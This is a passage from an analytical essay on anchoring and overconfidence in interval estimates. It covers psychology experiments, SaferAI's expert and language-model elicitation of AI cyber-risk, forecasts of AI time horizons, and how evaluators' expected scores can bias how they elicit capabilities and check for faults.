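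*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compared professionals and students but didn't vary the anchor. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half of the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

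On questions with percentages as answers, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, which was not a reliable difference. The experts' ranges were better centred, which raises coverage, but narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. On questions about quantities, such as the number of computers sold, experts did slightly better, with 43% against 36%. Their errors on these questions were smaller, but their ranges were no narrower.

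A narrow range from an expert is therefore not a sign of anchoring by itself. People who know more give narrower ranges, as they should, but the narrowing seems to cancel most of the gain in hit rate that their more accurate estimates would otherwise bring. In a follow-up experiment, 136 students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how often each group's ranges had contained the truth. They predicted about 75% for experts and 48% for novices, but the actual rates were 44% and 41%. People who rely on an expert's range are therefore likely to trust it too much, even when they know that experts are overconfident.

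### When somebody else supplies the number

A supplied number can also make people more confident in their estimates. *Confidently Biased* (Smith and Marshall, 2017) reports four studies in which people compared a quantity with a supplied anchor before estimating it. In the first two, they tended to be more confident in their estimates than people who saw no anchor. The third found no support for the explanation that they were more confident because they thought the anchor was useful information. The fourth supported another explanation, that people who have seen an anchor consider a narrower range of plausible values.

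This fits the higher ability ratings that Block and Harper found among people who were given guesses. But someone can feel surer of an estimate without changing the bounds they give. The fourth study in *Confidently Biased* links confidence to range width, so it is stronger evidence of narrowing than the rise in confidence alone.

In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) at University College Dublin and Lund University measured people's complete belief distributions. They asked 732 Americans about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on a particular Saturday. Before giving an estimate, most participants had to say whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546. Participants didn't know that these were the lowest and highest real prices that day. A control group saw no anchor.

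Some participants then estimated the average price. Others drew a histogram of all the prices, with 16 bars covering $0 to $799, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers had first checked that participants understood averages and could copy a histogram with the drawing tool.

The anchors moved both kinds of estimate. When people estimated only the average, those with the high anchor said $481 and those with the low anchor said $292, a difference of $189. When they drew a distribution, the averages were $418 and $339, a difference of $79, which is 58% smaller. Drawing a whole distribution may have left people with less attention for the anchor, or a single number may have less influence on an answer with 16 parts.

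The distributions were also less spread out after an anchor. Their standard deviation averaged $151 in the control group, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. Both reductions, of about 7% and 11%, are statistically significant, but Holm and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Their planned measure, the standard deviation divided by the average, fell only after the high anchor. After the low anchor, the average fell by about the same proportion as the standard deviation.

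A smaller spread did not always mean a worse answer. The control group put the average at $363, above the real figure of about $280, so the low anchor moved people closer to the truth and improved their accuracy scores, while the high anchor moved them further away.

A more basic problem with using this result as evidence of overconfidence is that participants described how much prices vary between hotels, not how unsure they were about one true value. Somebody can be certain that prices vary widely, or have no idea whether the average is $200 or $500 and still draw a narrow histogram around a guess. Holm and colleagues also asked participants how certain they were of their answers, and found no significant relationship between this certainty and the spread of the histograms. The experiment therefore shows that an anchor can narrow a distribution that people draw, but it doesn't establish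 that 90% intervals around an uncertain value would lose coverage.

Olson and colleagues studied an anchor that people had good reason to use. They ran an experiment in DAGGRE, a prediction market where forecasters estimated the chances of world events and could edit the market's current probability. They assigned about 1,275 people to give a low, a high and a best estimate before seeing the market, and a similar number to use the market as usual. In the first group, 412 people gave at least one estimate on a question that had been settled by the end, but only 80 edited the market, compared with 145 in the second group.

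People in the first group moved their answers towards the market's number once they saw it. Their first edits did not differ significantly from the second group's, so the estimates they had just written did not stop them from moving towards it. Their edits had a Brier score (the squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better) of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the second group, but that difference wasn't significant either.

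The paper's title reports a "lack of anchoring 'bias'", with the last word in quotation marks because Olson and colleagues didn't consider the market's influence on people a bias. The market combined other forecasters' knowledge, and they found no sign that following it made forecasts less accurate. This is a fair use of the word, though with so few active forecasters the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. It also didn't compare the widths of people's ranges with and without the market's number, so it provides no evidence for or against narrowing.

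### What could produce these effects?

Insufficient adjustment explains the shifts well, but it has trouble explaining why written guesses made ranges wider. It has also done poorly in tests of the process it proposes. If people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time.

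In one of the studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after learning that each was shorter than a high number or longer than a low one. Estimates with high anchors were on average 1,567 kilometres longer than those with low anchors, although the two sets of rivers had the same average length. Half of the participants had a time limit and finished in about half the time, but the anchors did not have a significantly stronger effect on them. This is not decisive, because the group with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried, and people may simply adjust faster when time is short. In two of the other studies, anchoring effects largely disappeared, so there was hardly any effect that time pressure could have changed. Röseler and colleagues reject the current version of the model but still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation.

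Another account is selective recall, in which an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Someone who has just considered a price of $546 may think of luxury hotels and forget the cheaper ones. This would explain both shift and narrowing, and it fits the finding that people with anchors consider fewer plausible values. But Röseler and colleagues regard the best-known version of this account as falsified, after other researchers failed to reproduce its key results. Unless new experiments support the account, its good fit with the data on width is weak evidence for it.

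The anchor may also change how people use numbers without changing their beliefs. A price of $300 looks high to someone who has just seen $134, so a person who thinks of Rome as expensive may express this with a smaller number. If the anchor simply rescales people's answers, the spread should change in proportion to the average. The Rome experiment can be used to compare this prediction with the formula for insufficient adjustment, using the shift in the average to work out how strong the anchor's pull was.

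| Anchor | Average price | Actual spread | Spread if both ends move towards the anchor | Spread if the scale changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $363 | $151 | | |
| $134 | $339 | $141 | $135 | $141 |
| $546 | $418 | $134 | $106 | $174 |

Both predictions are close for the low anchor, and a change of scale fits almost exactly. For the high anchor, a change of scale predicts that the spread would grow with the average, but it narrowed. A pull towards the anchor correctly predicts narrowing, but nearly three times as much as occurred. The high anchor also made the histograms more symmetrical, which an equal pull on every part could not do. These predictions are crude, but they suggest that neither mechanism in its simplest form explains the results alone.

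A preference for informative answers could make ranges narrow even without an anchor. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000 after one person estimated $480,000–$520,000 and another estimated $200,000–$800,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many people would probably consider the first more useful. Earlier experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found that people weigh accuracy against informativeness both when they give ranges and when they judge other people's.

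Feedback may strengthen the habit. A listener can see at once that a range is too wide to be useful, but it takes many ranges and their true values to discover that somebody's 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time. This explains why experts and novices are similarly overconfident, and perhaps why the stated probability had so little influence in Block and Harper's experiments. It can only be a partial explanation, because it does not explain why an arbitrary number on a wheel moves anyone's best guess.

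The width of a person's range may also affect how strongly an anchor influences them. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) argues that people have a wider range of plausible values for larger quantities, which makes their estimates easier for an anchor to influence. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchors had larger effects on estimates of larger quantities. On this view, people who honestly give wide ranges may be the most easily shifted, and a comparison between different people could make anchors look harmless because the most affected people also have the widest ranges.

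### How much narrowing can an anchor account for?

The evidence for a shift is much stronger than the evidence for narrowing. Supplied numbers moved people's estimates in the wheel experiment, in Block and Harper's work, and in studies of Rome hotel prices and river lengths, sometimes by a large amount. A shift is harder to define for self-made guesses, because the guess is the person's own estimate. Block and Harper found that people set their bounds at equal ratios below and above a written guess, at roughly half and twice the guess for unfamiliar quantities. People who believe their guess would do this with or without a bias. Writing a guess also didn't significantly increase the error.

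Whether an expected value narrows people's ranges depends on where the value comes from. In most experiments, writing down their own guess left people's ranges the same or made them wider. Heywood-Smith and colleagues' result is the exception, and expertise doesn't explain the difference, as far as Bruza and colleagues could test it. Supplied numbers sometimes narrow ranges, but the effect varies between experiments, and none of these studies has clearly shown that this narrowing lowers coverage.

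Even if the effect is real, it may be too small to explain why people's ranges are so narrow. Suppose a person's 90% ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time without an anchor, and an anchor shifts and narrows them by as much as the high anchor changed the distributions of hotel prices. If errors follow a bell curve, the shift alone reduces coverage to 88%, the narrowing alone to 86%, and both together to 83%. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, 90% ranges had coverage of about 40% without any supplied number. Well-centred ranges would have to be only about a third as wide as they should be to have such low coverage.

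A defender of Tversky and Kahneman could reply that people who were not given a number had already anchored on a silent guess, so most of the narrowing happened before the comparison began. These experiments do not rule this out, because nobody has found a way to make people set bounds without first having some idea of the answer. But if the silent guess is the main cause, hiding last year's score from evaluators would not help much, since they would come up with their own number.

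An evaluator who works out an expected score from earlier results and writes it down resembles the participants who wrote their own guesses, while one who gets the developer's figure resembles those who received a guess. Even within a team, if one person makes the forecast and another sets the range, the second gets the number without the struggle of producing it, as in Block and Harper's pairs. An evaluator's forecast usually rests on much better evidence than a student's guess about Singapore, so a narrower range may be justified, but someone who receives only the number can't see how uncertain the steps behind it were.

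## How wide are forecasts of AI scores and risks, and how often are they right?

Experts who estimate the risk from an AI model usually receive a number before they start. This is often a baseline, such as how often a type of cyberattack succeeds without AI, and they estimate how much a model with certain test scores would raise it. The width of their ranges depends on the baseline, on what they think the scores mean and on what they hear from each other.

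### Five hacking tasks and a baseline of 25%

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop run by the organisation SaferAI. The workshop covered one step in an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group has to create malware and get it running. The organisers gave the experts a figure of 25% for the group's chance of success without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

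The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a probability, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

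Nine experts attended in two separate groups. Two left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two others who had misread the question, so only five have a full set of usable estimates. The averages below come from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Lowest and highest final estimate |
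|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30%, 28% | 42%, 27% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 43%, 42% | 27%, 28% | 27–45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% | 30–45% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% | 33–60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% | 38–75% |

For the hardest task, the five final estimates average 58%, but nobody gave an answer near that. Both people in Group B said 38%, and the three in Group A said 70% or 75%.

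The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A reasoned that because many criminal groups have limited skills, a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware work is messy. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Repeating the benchmark or adding more puzzles would make the model's score more precise but wouldn't settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real activity, such as trials of how much a model helps people.

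Most experts changed their estimates very little after the discussions. The median change was one percentage point, and only 4 of 29 estimates moved by more than five points. A member of Group B made the largest change, lowering an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. The other two members had given 25% and 25.5%. The same expert's first estimate for the next, harder task was 25.1%. The discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding, or the expert may have deferred to the others.

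The discussions made each group look more certain than the experts were as a whole. On the four-hour task, the spread of estimates fell from 20 points to 5 in Group A and from 3 points to zero in Group B, while the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. If SaferAI had invited only the people in Group B, it would have reported 38% for the hardest task with no disagreement. The five estimates, like five hacking tasks on one server, therefore provide less information than five independent ones would.

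Some participants also felt a pull to raise their estimate with each new task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The pull can't have been overwhelming, since two of the five people who finished gave a lower final estimate for the third task than for the second. To measure it, the organisers would have to show the tasks to different people in different orders.

### From single probabilities to ranges

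The experts in the workshop gave one probability per question, so nobody can say how wide their own ranges would have been. In December 2025, SaferAI published a fuller method that does ask for ranges. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the expected yearly damage $R$ from one kind of attack into factors:

$$R = N \times n \times \left(\prod_i p_i\right) \times D$$

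Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $n$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. Each $p_i$ is the chance of completing one step of the attack, given success in the earlier steps. SaferAI first uses incident reports and other historical data to estimate all the factors for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. Experts then see these baselines and estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

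For every estimate, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They first do this alone, then discuss the results in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then give their final estimates alone. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because SaferAI combines their final estimates mathematically.

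*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports on nine experts who used this method to estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI had approached 43 experts. Each participant had to make about 50 estimates per round, each with its own range, to cover ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The work takes weeks or months, which helps explain why such panels are small.

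Murray and colleagues tested whether the experts' ranges reflected their disagreements by checking whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Their reasoning was that people who find themselves far from equally informed colleagues should be less sure of their answer. The rank correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert, whose ranges were hardly any wider for unusual estimates, to 0.8 for another.

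This comparison can't show whose ranges were too narrow because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group might be wrong. An expert who gave a narrow range and disagreed with the group could then be right. The correlation may also mix dollar amounts with probabilities. If so, it will look high for almost anyone, because both the widths and the distances are larger in dollars.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Part of this disagreement is probably real uncertainty about abilities that nobody has yet seen in use. But a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts can be, while one expert can easily expect ten times as many attackers as another.

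SaferAI keeps these disagreements when it calculates the total. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. For the malware workshop, this procedure would give one cluster of results around 38% and another above 70%, which is more informative than a single figure of 58%.

The resulting distribution of yearly damage was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the results. For example, if nine draws in ten give damage of $1 million and the tenth gives $100 million, the middle half of the results are all $1 million, but the mean is $10.9 million. The error bars in SaferAI's charts show only the middle half, so someone who read them as the range of plausible damage would overlook the rare, very costly outcomes that dominate the expected loss. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers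 for decisions at this stage.

### Is the baseline information or an anchor?

A baseline helps experts understand what the question means. In the malware workshop, one expert used the 25% figure to infer how skilled the criminals already were, and concluded that a model able to solve only the easiest task would add little. Without the figure, each expert would have imagined a different criminal group, and their answers would have differed partly for that reason.

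The experts clearly started from the 25% baseline. Nobody gave a probability below 25%, and answers such as 25.1% and 25.5% make sense only as 25% plus a small addition. This doesn't show an error, since the organisers had asked how much a model would help. The baseline would be a harmful anchor if the experts stayed closer to it than their evidence justified.

Detecting that requires showing different baselines to different experts. SaferAI ran a similar test on one cybersecurity specialist who reviewed its baselines. Murray and colleagues changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, because a reviewer who accepted whatever he saw would have missed them. But by the zero-failure formula used earlier for failed attempts, a reviewer who catches three errors out of three could still miss up to 63% of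 such errors. A person can also reject a number and still end up closer to it than if they had never seen it, as happened in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The test shows that this reviewer could spot wrong baselines, but it gives little evidence about whether plausible ones pull estimates towards them.

In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without it. Murray and colleagues suggest that the expert ignored the baseline, which would mean that experts don't always use all the information they receive. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was wrong. Suppose the baseline was 300 attacks and the expert answered 100, but believed the correct figure without AI was 50. The expert would then think that AI doubles the number of attacks, while the calculation would show a fall of two thirds. Asking experts for their own baseline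 before showing them the official one would reveal which explanation was right.

A shared baseline can also make a group's estimates look more precise than they are, even if nobody is biased. In the malware workshop, the final estimates for the easiest task lay between 25.5% and 30%, largely because every expert had received the same 25% baseline. If the true rate without AI were 10% or 50%, all the experts would be wrong, and the spread between their estimates wouldn't show it. SaferAI's later models reduce this problem by using a range for each baseline. Those ranges have to be wide because attackers publish little about their failures and published sources often conflict.

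It is therefore certain that the baseline gives these experts information and that they share its error. It plausibly also anchors them, since the students in the experiments moved towards other people's guesses, but no study of AI risk estimates has measured this effect.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Nobody can yet say how often estimates of AI risk are right, because hardly any can be compared with an outcome. The malware estimates are conditional on a model's ability, and there is no public record of how many criminal groups try to create malware and fail. Murray and colleagues note that two methods may agree and both be wrong. They propose recording predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, then comparing them with the results. They also hope to use data from companies that track attacks, but models, attackers and defences all change at once, so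 it is hard to tell what caused a trend. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the baseline.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It gave them a baseline of 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, the best measured horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

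That is still slightly below the forecast, so the May result alone didn't prove the median wrong. But time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, and measured in doublings, nearly 90% of the expected growth had happened with almost eight months left. A further 10% rise in the horizon was enough to pass the forecast. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the two trends METR used in November 2025, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours.

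The median was very probably too low, possibly because experts stayed too close to the stated baseline of 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or roughly eight months of growth on the slower trend and five on the faster one. Experts may also have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that a trend in short tasks would continue into long ones. The survey can't separate these explanations because it gave everyone the same baseline.

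A low median doesn't by itself mean that the experts' intervals were too narrow. Suppose two experts both give a median forecast of 3.4 hours, and the outcome is 7 hours. The first expert's 90% interval is 2.5–5 hours and the second's is 1.8–12 hours. Their medians are equally wrong, but only the second expert's interval includes the outcome.

A single question can't show that forecasters habitually make either error. If their medians are sound, about half of all outcomes should be higher, so one high outcome is unremarkable. Five high outcomes out of five would happen by chance about 3% of the time, provided the questions were independent. Forecasts about AI in the same year usually aren't independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can raise the results on several benchmarks at once. Asking more experts the same question doesn't help either, because all their forecasts are checked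 against the same outcome.

The upper end of METR's projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's models came close to that in February, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and had probably passed it by May, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, so this doesn't make it wrong. But it suggests that the bound would have been too low, or nearly so, for the best model from any developer. Even that is uncertain, because the interval around the Mythos Preview figure started well below 13 hours, so an apparent miss could come from error in the measurement rather than in the forecast.

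The measure can also change before the forecast is scored. METR's new task suite changed the estimate of GPT-5's horizon, and a change that large could easily determine whether a forecast of 3.4 hours counts as too low, too high or about right. Forecasters therefore need to know which version of the tasks will be used for scoring, and whether their range should allow for the risk that evaluators revise the tasks.

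### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's nine models of cyber risk contain thousands of values to estimate, far too many to ask people for. So it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Claude analysed each benchmark task, proposed a range, checked for signs of overconfidence, and gave a final estimate. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

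Murray and colleagues could compare a language model's estimates with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on small companies. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if the model's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half of the experts' figures, its estimated loss is one eighth as large. At some levels of AI ability, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the model's.

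A pull towards the baseline would explain the model's low estimates, but so would its stated reasons. They expressed the same doubt as Group B in the workshop, that solving hacking puzzles is strong evidence of what would happen in real attacks. In earlier tests, the model's estimates had also resembled those of one of the two human groups, and SaferAI describes it as consistent with the more conservative experts. Until there are outcomes to check the estimates against, agreement with the cautious group is no better evidence of accuracy than agreement with the other group.

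The language model's estimates varied less across its five roles than the human experts' estimates varied from each other. The smaller spread could reflect real agreement, but the roles all rely on the same training, so they probably share many errors. Five answers from one model should therefore narrow a range less than answers from five separate experts.

As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes, which is sensible when nobody has seen such a system in use, but the language model's uncertainty stayed about the same. The model's ranges were also less consistent than the experts' on the test that compares the width of a range with its distance from the group's average.

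In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave the language model a wide and lopsided baseline range, and it returned a much narrower and more symmetrical one. This can make AI look harmless. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its limits and $m$ is the most likely value. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is $4.8 million. If the language model then estimates $2.2 million with AI, with limits of $1.5 million and $4 million, the mean is $2.4 million. Its best guess has risen by 10%, but the expected damage has halved.

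SaferAI thinks this effect helps explain why two of its nine models, those for espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, show less risk with current AI than with no AI. The language model's output also included the argument that current tools would hinder such attackers. An analyst who looked only at the best guesses would miss the narrowing, so anyone who uses a language model this way should compare its ranges with the baseline ranges before calculating a total.

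The language model's estimates were also sometimes illogical. SaferAI told it to assume an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, so the estimated help should never fall as the task gets harder, but sometimes it did. The human experts' totals rose steadily, perhaps because the experts saw all the tasks together and could make their answers consistent. The language model was more consistent when SaferAI asked about systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. According to Murray and colleagues, the estimates based on the two benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which makes them repeatable, though they could still be wrong.

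### Do anchors influence language models?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly with different anchors, which SaferAI couldn't easily do with busy experts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this for 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts said that the anchor came from a random generator, and others said that it came from a reliable source. This separates the effect of merely seeing a number from the effect of being given information, which a displayed baseline mixes together.

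Jhang measures the effect with an index:

$$I = \frac{\ln E_{\text{high}} - \ln E_{\text{low}}}{\ln A_{\text{high}} - \ln A_{\text{low}}}$$

$A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the anchors, and $E_{\text{high}}$ and $E_{\text{low}}$ are the model's estimates after seeing each one. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

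With random anchors, the small model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates after the two anchors differed by about 3%. Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, also showed little effect.

A model can get a low anchoring index because it recalls the correct answer, so a low index is limited evidence that the model resists anchors. In a preliminary test, three of Jhang's six model set-ups recalled so many answers that he dropped their formal anchoring tests. No model can recall the future damage from AI-assisted attacks, so anchors could shift the same models' estimates of that damage much more.

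Other recent findings also conflict on whether stronger models resist anchors. In Jhang's summary, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible, and Takenami and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun reported in 2026 that stronger GPT models still followed anchors, even when prompted to ignore the number or to reason step by step. The type of task and the wording of the prompt probably matter as much as model size. Evaluators who want to use a model as an estimator should therefore test it on their own questions, with two or more baselines.

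A popular remedy for anchoring is to ask for several estimates and average them. In Jhang's experiment, the models gave five estimates in a single response and weighted each by how likely it was. This reduced Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The gap between gpt-oss-120b's estimates after high and low anchors grew from about 3% to 17%. These are descriptive averages, not confirmed effects, but they don't support the idea that the remedy works for every model.

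The same inconsistency appeared in other tasks. In one, Jhang told a model that an event had happened and then had it estimate the event's probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 11 percentage points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. Jhang had chosen the whole experiment's 45 comparisons in advance. Eleven gave a reliable result in one direction or the other, and only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error was clearly larger than the minimum he had set as meaningful.

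In a follow-up, Jhang tested four ways of asking on four other model set-ups, using problems with exact answers. Some problems required the models to update a probability after new evidence. Others gave the success or failure rates of two groups and asked for the combined success rate. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Updating a probability | Combining two rates |
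|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| The calculation in steps, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Giving five estimates increased the error on the updating problems and reduced it on the combination problems. Working through the calculation was the best method for updating and at least as good as any other for combining, as expected for problems that can be calculated. Most risk estimates can't be calculated this way, though splitting a risk into factors, as SaferAI does, brings them somewhat closer. Asking for weights increased the updating error by 2.75 points, whereas using those weights to average the same five answers, instead of taking a plain average, changed it by only about 0.05 points.

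The spread of several estimates is not necessarily a reliable range. For one question about an unlikely combination of a job and a hobby, a model gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Asked separately for one estimate, it gave 2%. The five estimates span 0.5–5%, but the model wrote them in a single response, where each could depend on those before it, and it attached no probability to that range. Jhang examined such spreads only as an exploration and says they need testing on new tasks before anyone uses them to predict the size of a model's errors.

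## Can an expected score change how an evaluation is run and checked?

The experts in SaferAI's studies saw a baseline and wrote down a number. Evaluators who test a real model make many more decisions before they report a score, and an expected score could affect several of those decisions. They might stop improving the prompts and tools once the model reaches the expected score, look for faults only in surprising results, or report the settings that gave the most plausible score. Any of these can move a result towards the expectation even if every score in the logs is genuine.

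### Stopping once the score looks right

Capability elicitation has no natural end, because another prompt or tool might always help. Suppose a model scores 20% without any tuning and could reach 60%, and each round of elicitation closes 30% of the remaining gap. After $k$ rounds, the score is

$$S_k = 60 - 40 \times 0.7^k$$

A team that expects a score of 40% reaches it after two rounds of elicitation and may conclude that its elicitation has worked. A team that expects 55% needs six rounds to reach it, so it reports a score 15 points higher for the same model. A team that ignored its forecast and stopped when a round added less than 2 points would do seven rounds and report 57%.

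Expecting too high a score is also risky. A team that hopes for 80% may keep adjusting its prompts until they fit the quirks of these tasks, unless it reserves separate tasks for the final score.

Stopping when the result matches expectations can distort even a simple count. The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that only 3 experiments in 100,000 would match the theory of heredity as closely as Gregor Mendel's pea experiments did. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* mentions two innocent explanations that historians have proposed. Mendel may have classified ambiguous peas in favour of his theory, or he may have kept a running count and stopped when it reached the ratio he expected.

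Stopping a test when the running success rate matches the expected score can have a large effect on the result of a short test. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attempts, but the evaluator expects 40%. The evaluator plans up to 20 attempts, checks the success rate after each one from the fifth onwards, and stops as soon as it is 40% or lower. About 38% of such tests will end with a rate that low, compared with 6% of tests that always run to 20 attempts. Most of these low results come from stopping at the fifth attempt, when the model will have two or fewer successes about a third of the time by chance.

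### Checking only the surprises

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a habit familiar to many scientists. Experimenters compare their result with the accepted one and, if the two disagree, look for a bug. They probably find one, because most analyses contain some, and they keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. According to the paper, their mistake is to stop looking when the results agree instead of when they have dealt with all substantial biases.

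Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull may have made this mistake when they first measured the pressure of light and found that it agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later discovered that they had used a wrong constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made several errors with units. With these corrected, the result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the errors had made the result disagree with the theory.

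Evaluators who check only surprising results could underestimate a strong model. Suppose the model's true score is 60, the evaluators expect 40, and 30% of set-ups have a fault that lowers the score by 20 points. A sound set-up gives an unexpected 60, so the evaluators check it, find nothing wrong and report 60. A faulty set-up gives the expected 40, so they report it without checking and miss the fault. As a result, 30% of reports understate the model's score by 20 points.

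If evaluators examine every run and find and fix 90% of the faults, 3% of reports are wrong. If they can examine only 70% of runs, they should choose them at random, which would leave 11% of reports wrong. Examining only the surprises can also do harm, because searching hard for reasons why 60 is too high may turn up a harmless oddity. If evaluators wrongly lower one in ten sound results to 40, the share of wrong reports rises from 30% to 37%.

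Selective checking can also make the stated range too narrow. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) warns that physicists look harder for extra sources of uncertainty when a result disagrees with their expectation. This implies that the interval for a result that agrees may leave out sources of error that are still present.

### Why evaluators compare results with expectations

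July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start with small runs and confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range" before spending much on computing. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigating large differences.

Comparing a score with the one the developer reported can help evaluators catch faults in the set-up. The company that hosts a model may have compressed it to save money or limited how much text it can read, and an evaluator may have formatted the prompts incorrectly. Such faults can be hard to see from an average score alone. If a developer reports 80% and an outside team gets 45%, the team's set-up is probably broken, and the team should check it before paying for the full evaluation.

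The comparison works well when expectations are usually right. Suppose evaluators expect a score of 40 in each of 100 evaluations. The model's true score is 40 in 80 of them and 60 in the other 20, and 30% of set-ups again have a fault that lowers the score by 20 points.

| First score | Model is as good as expected | Model is better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 cases, all faulty | None |
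| 40 | 56 cases, all sound | 6 cases, all faulty |
| 60 | None | 14 cases, all sound |

The evaluators examine only the 24 unexpectedly low scores and find 80% of the faults with about a quarter of the work. But the six faulty set-ups they miss all involve models that are better than expected, which are the worst cases for a safety evaluation to miss.

How much comfort should evaluators take from a score that matches their forecast? If $f$ is the share of faulty set-ups and $q$ is the probability that the forecast is right, the chance that a matching score came from a faulty set-up is

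$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{f(1-q)}{f(1-q) + (1-f)q}$$

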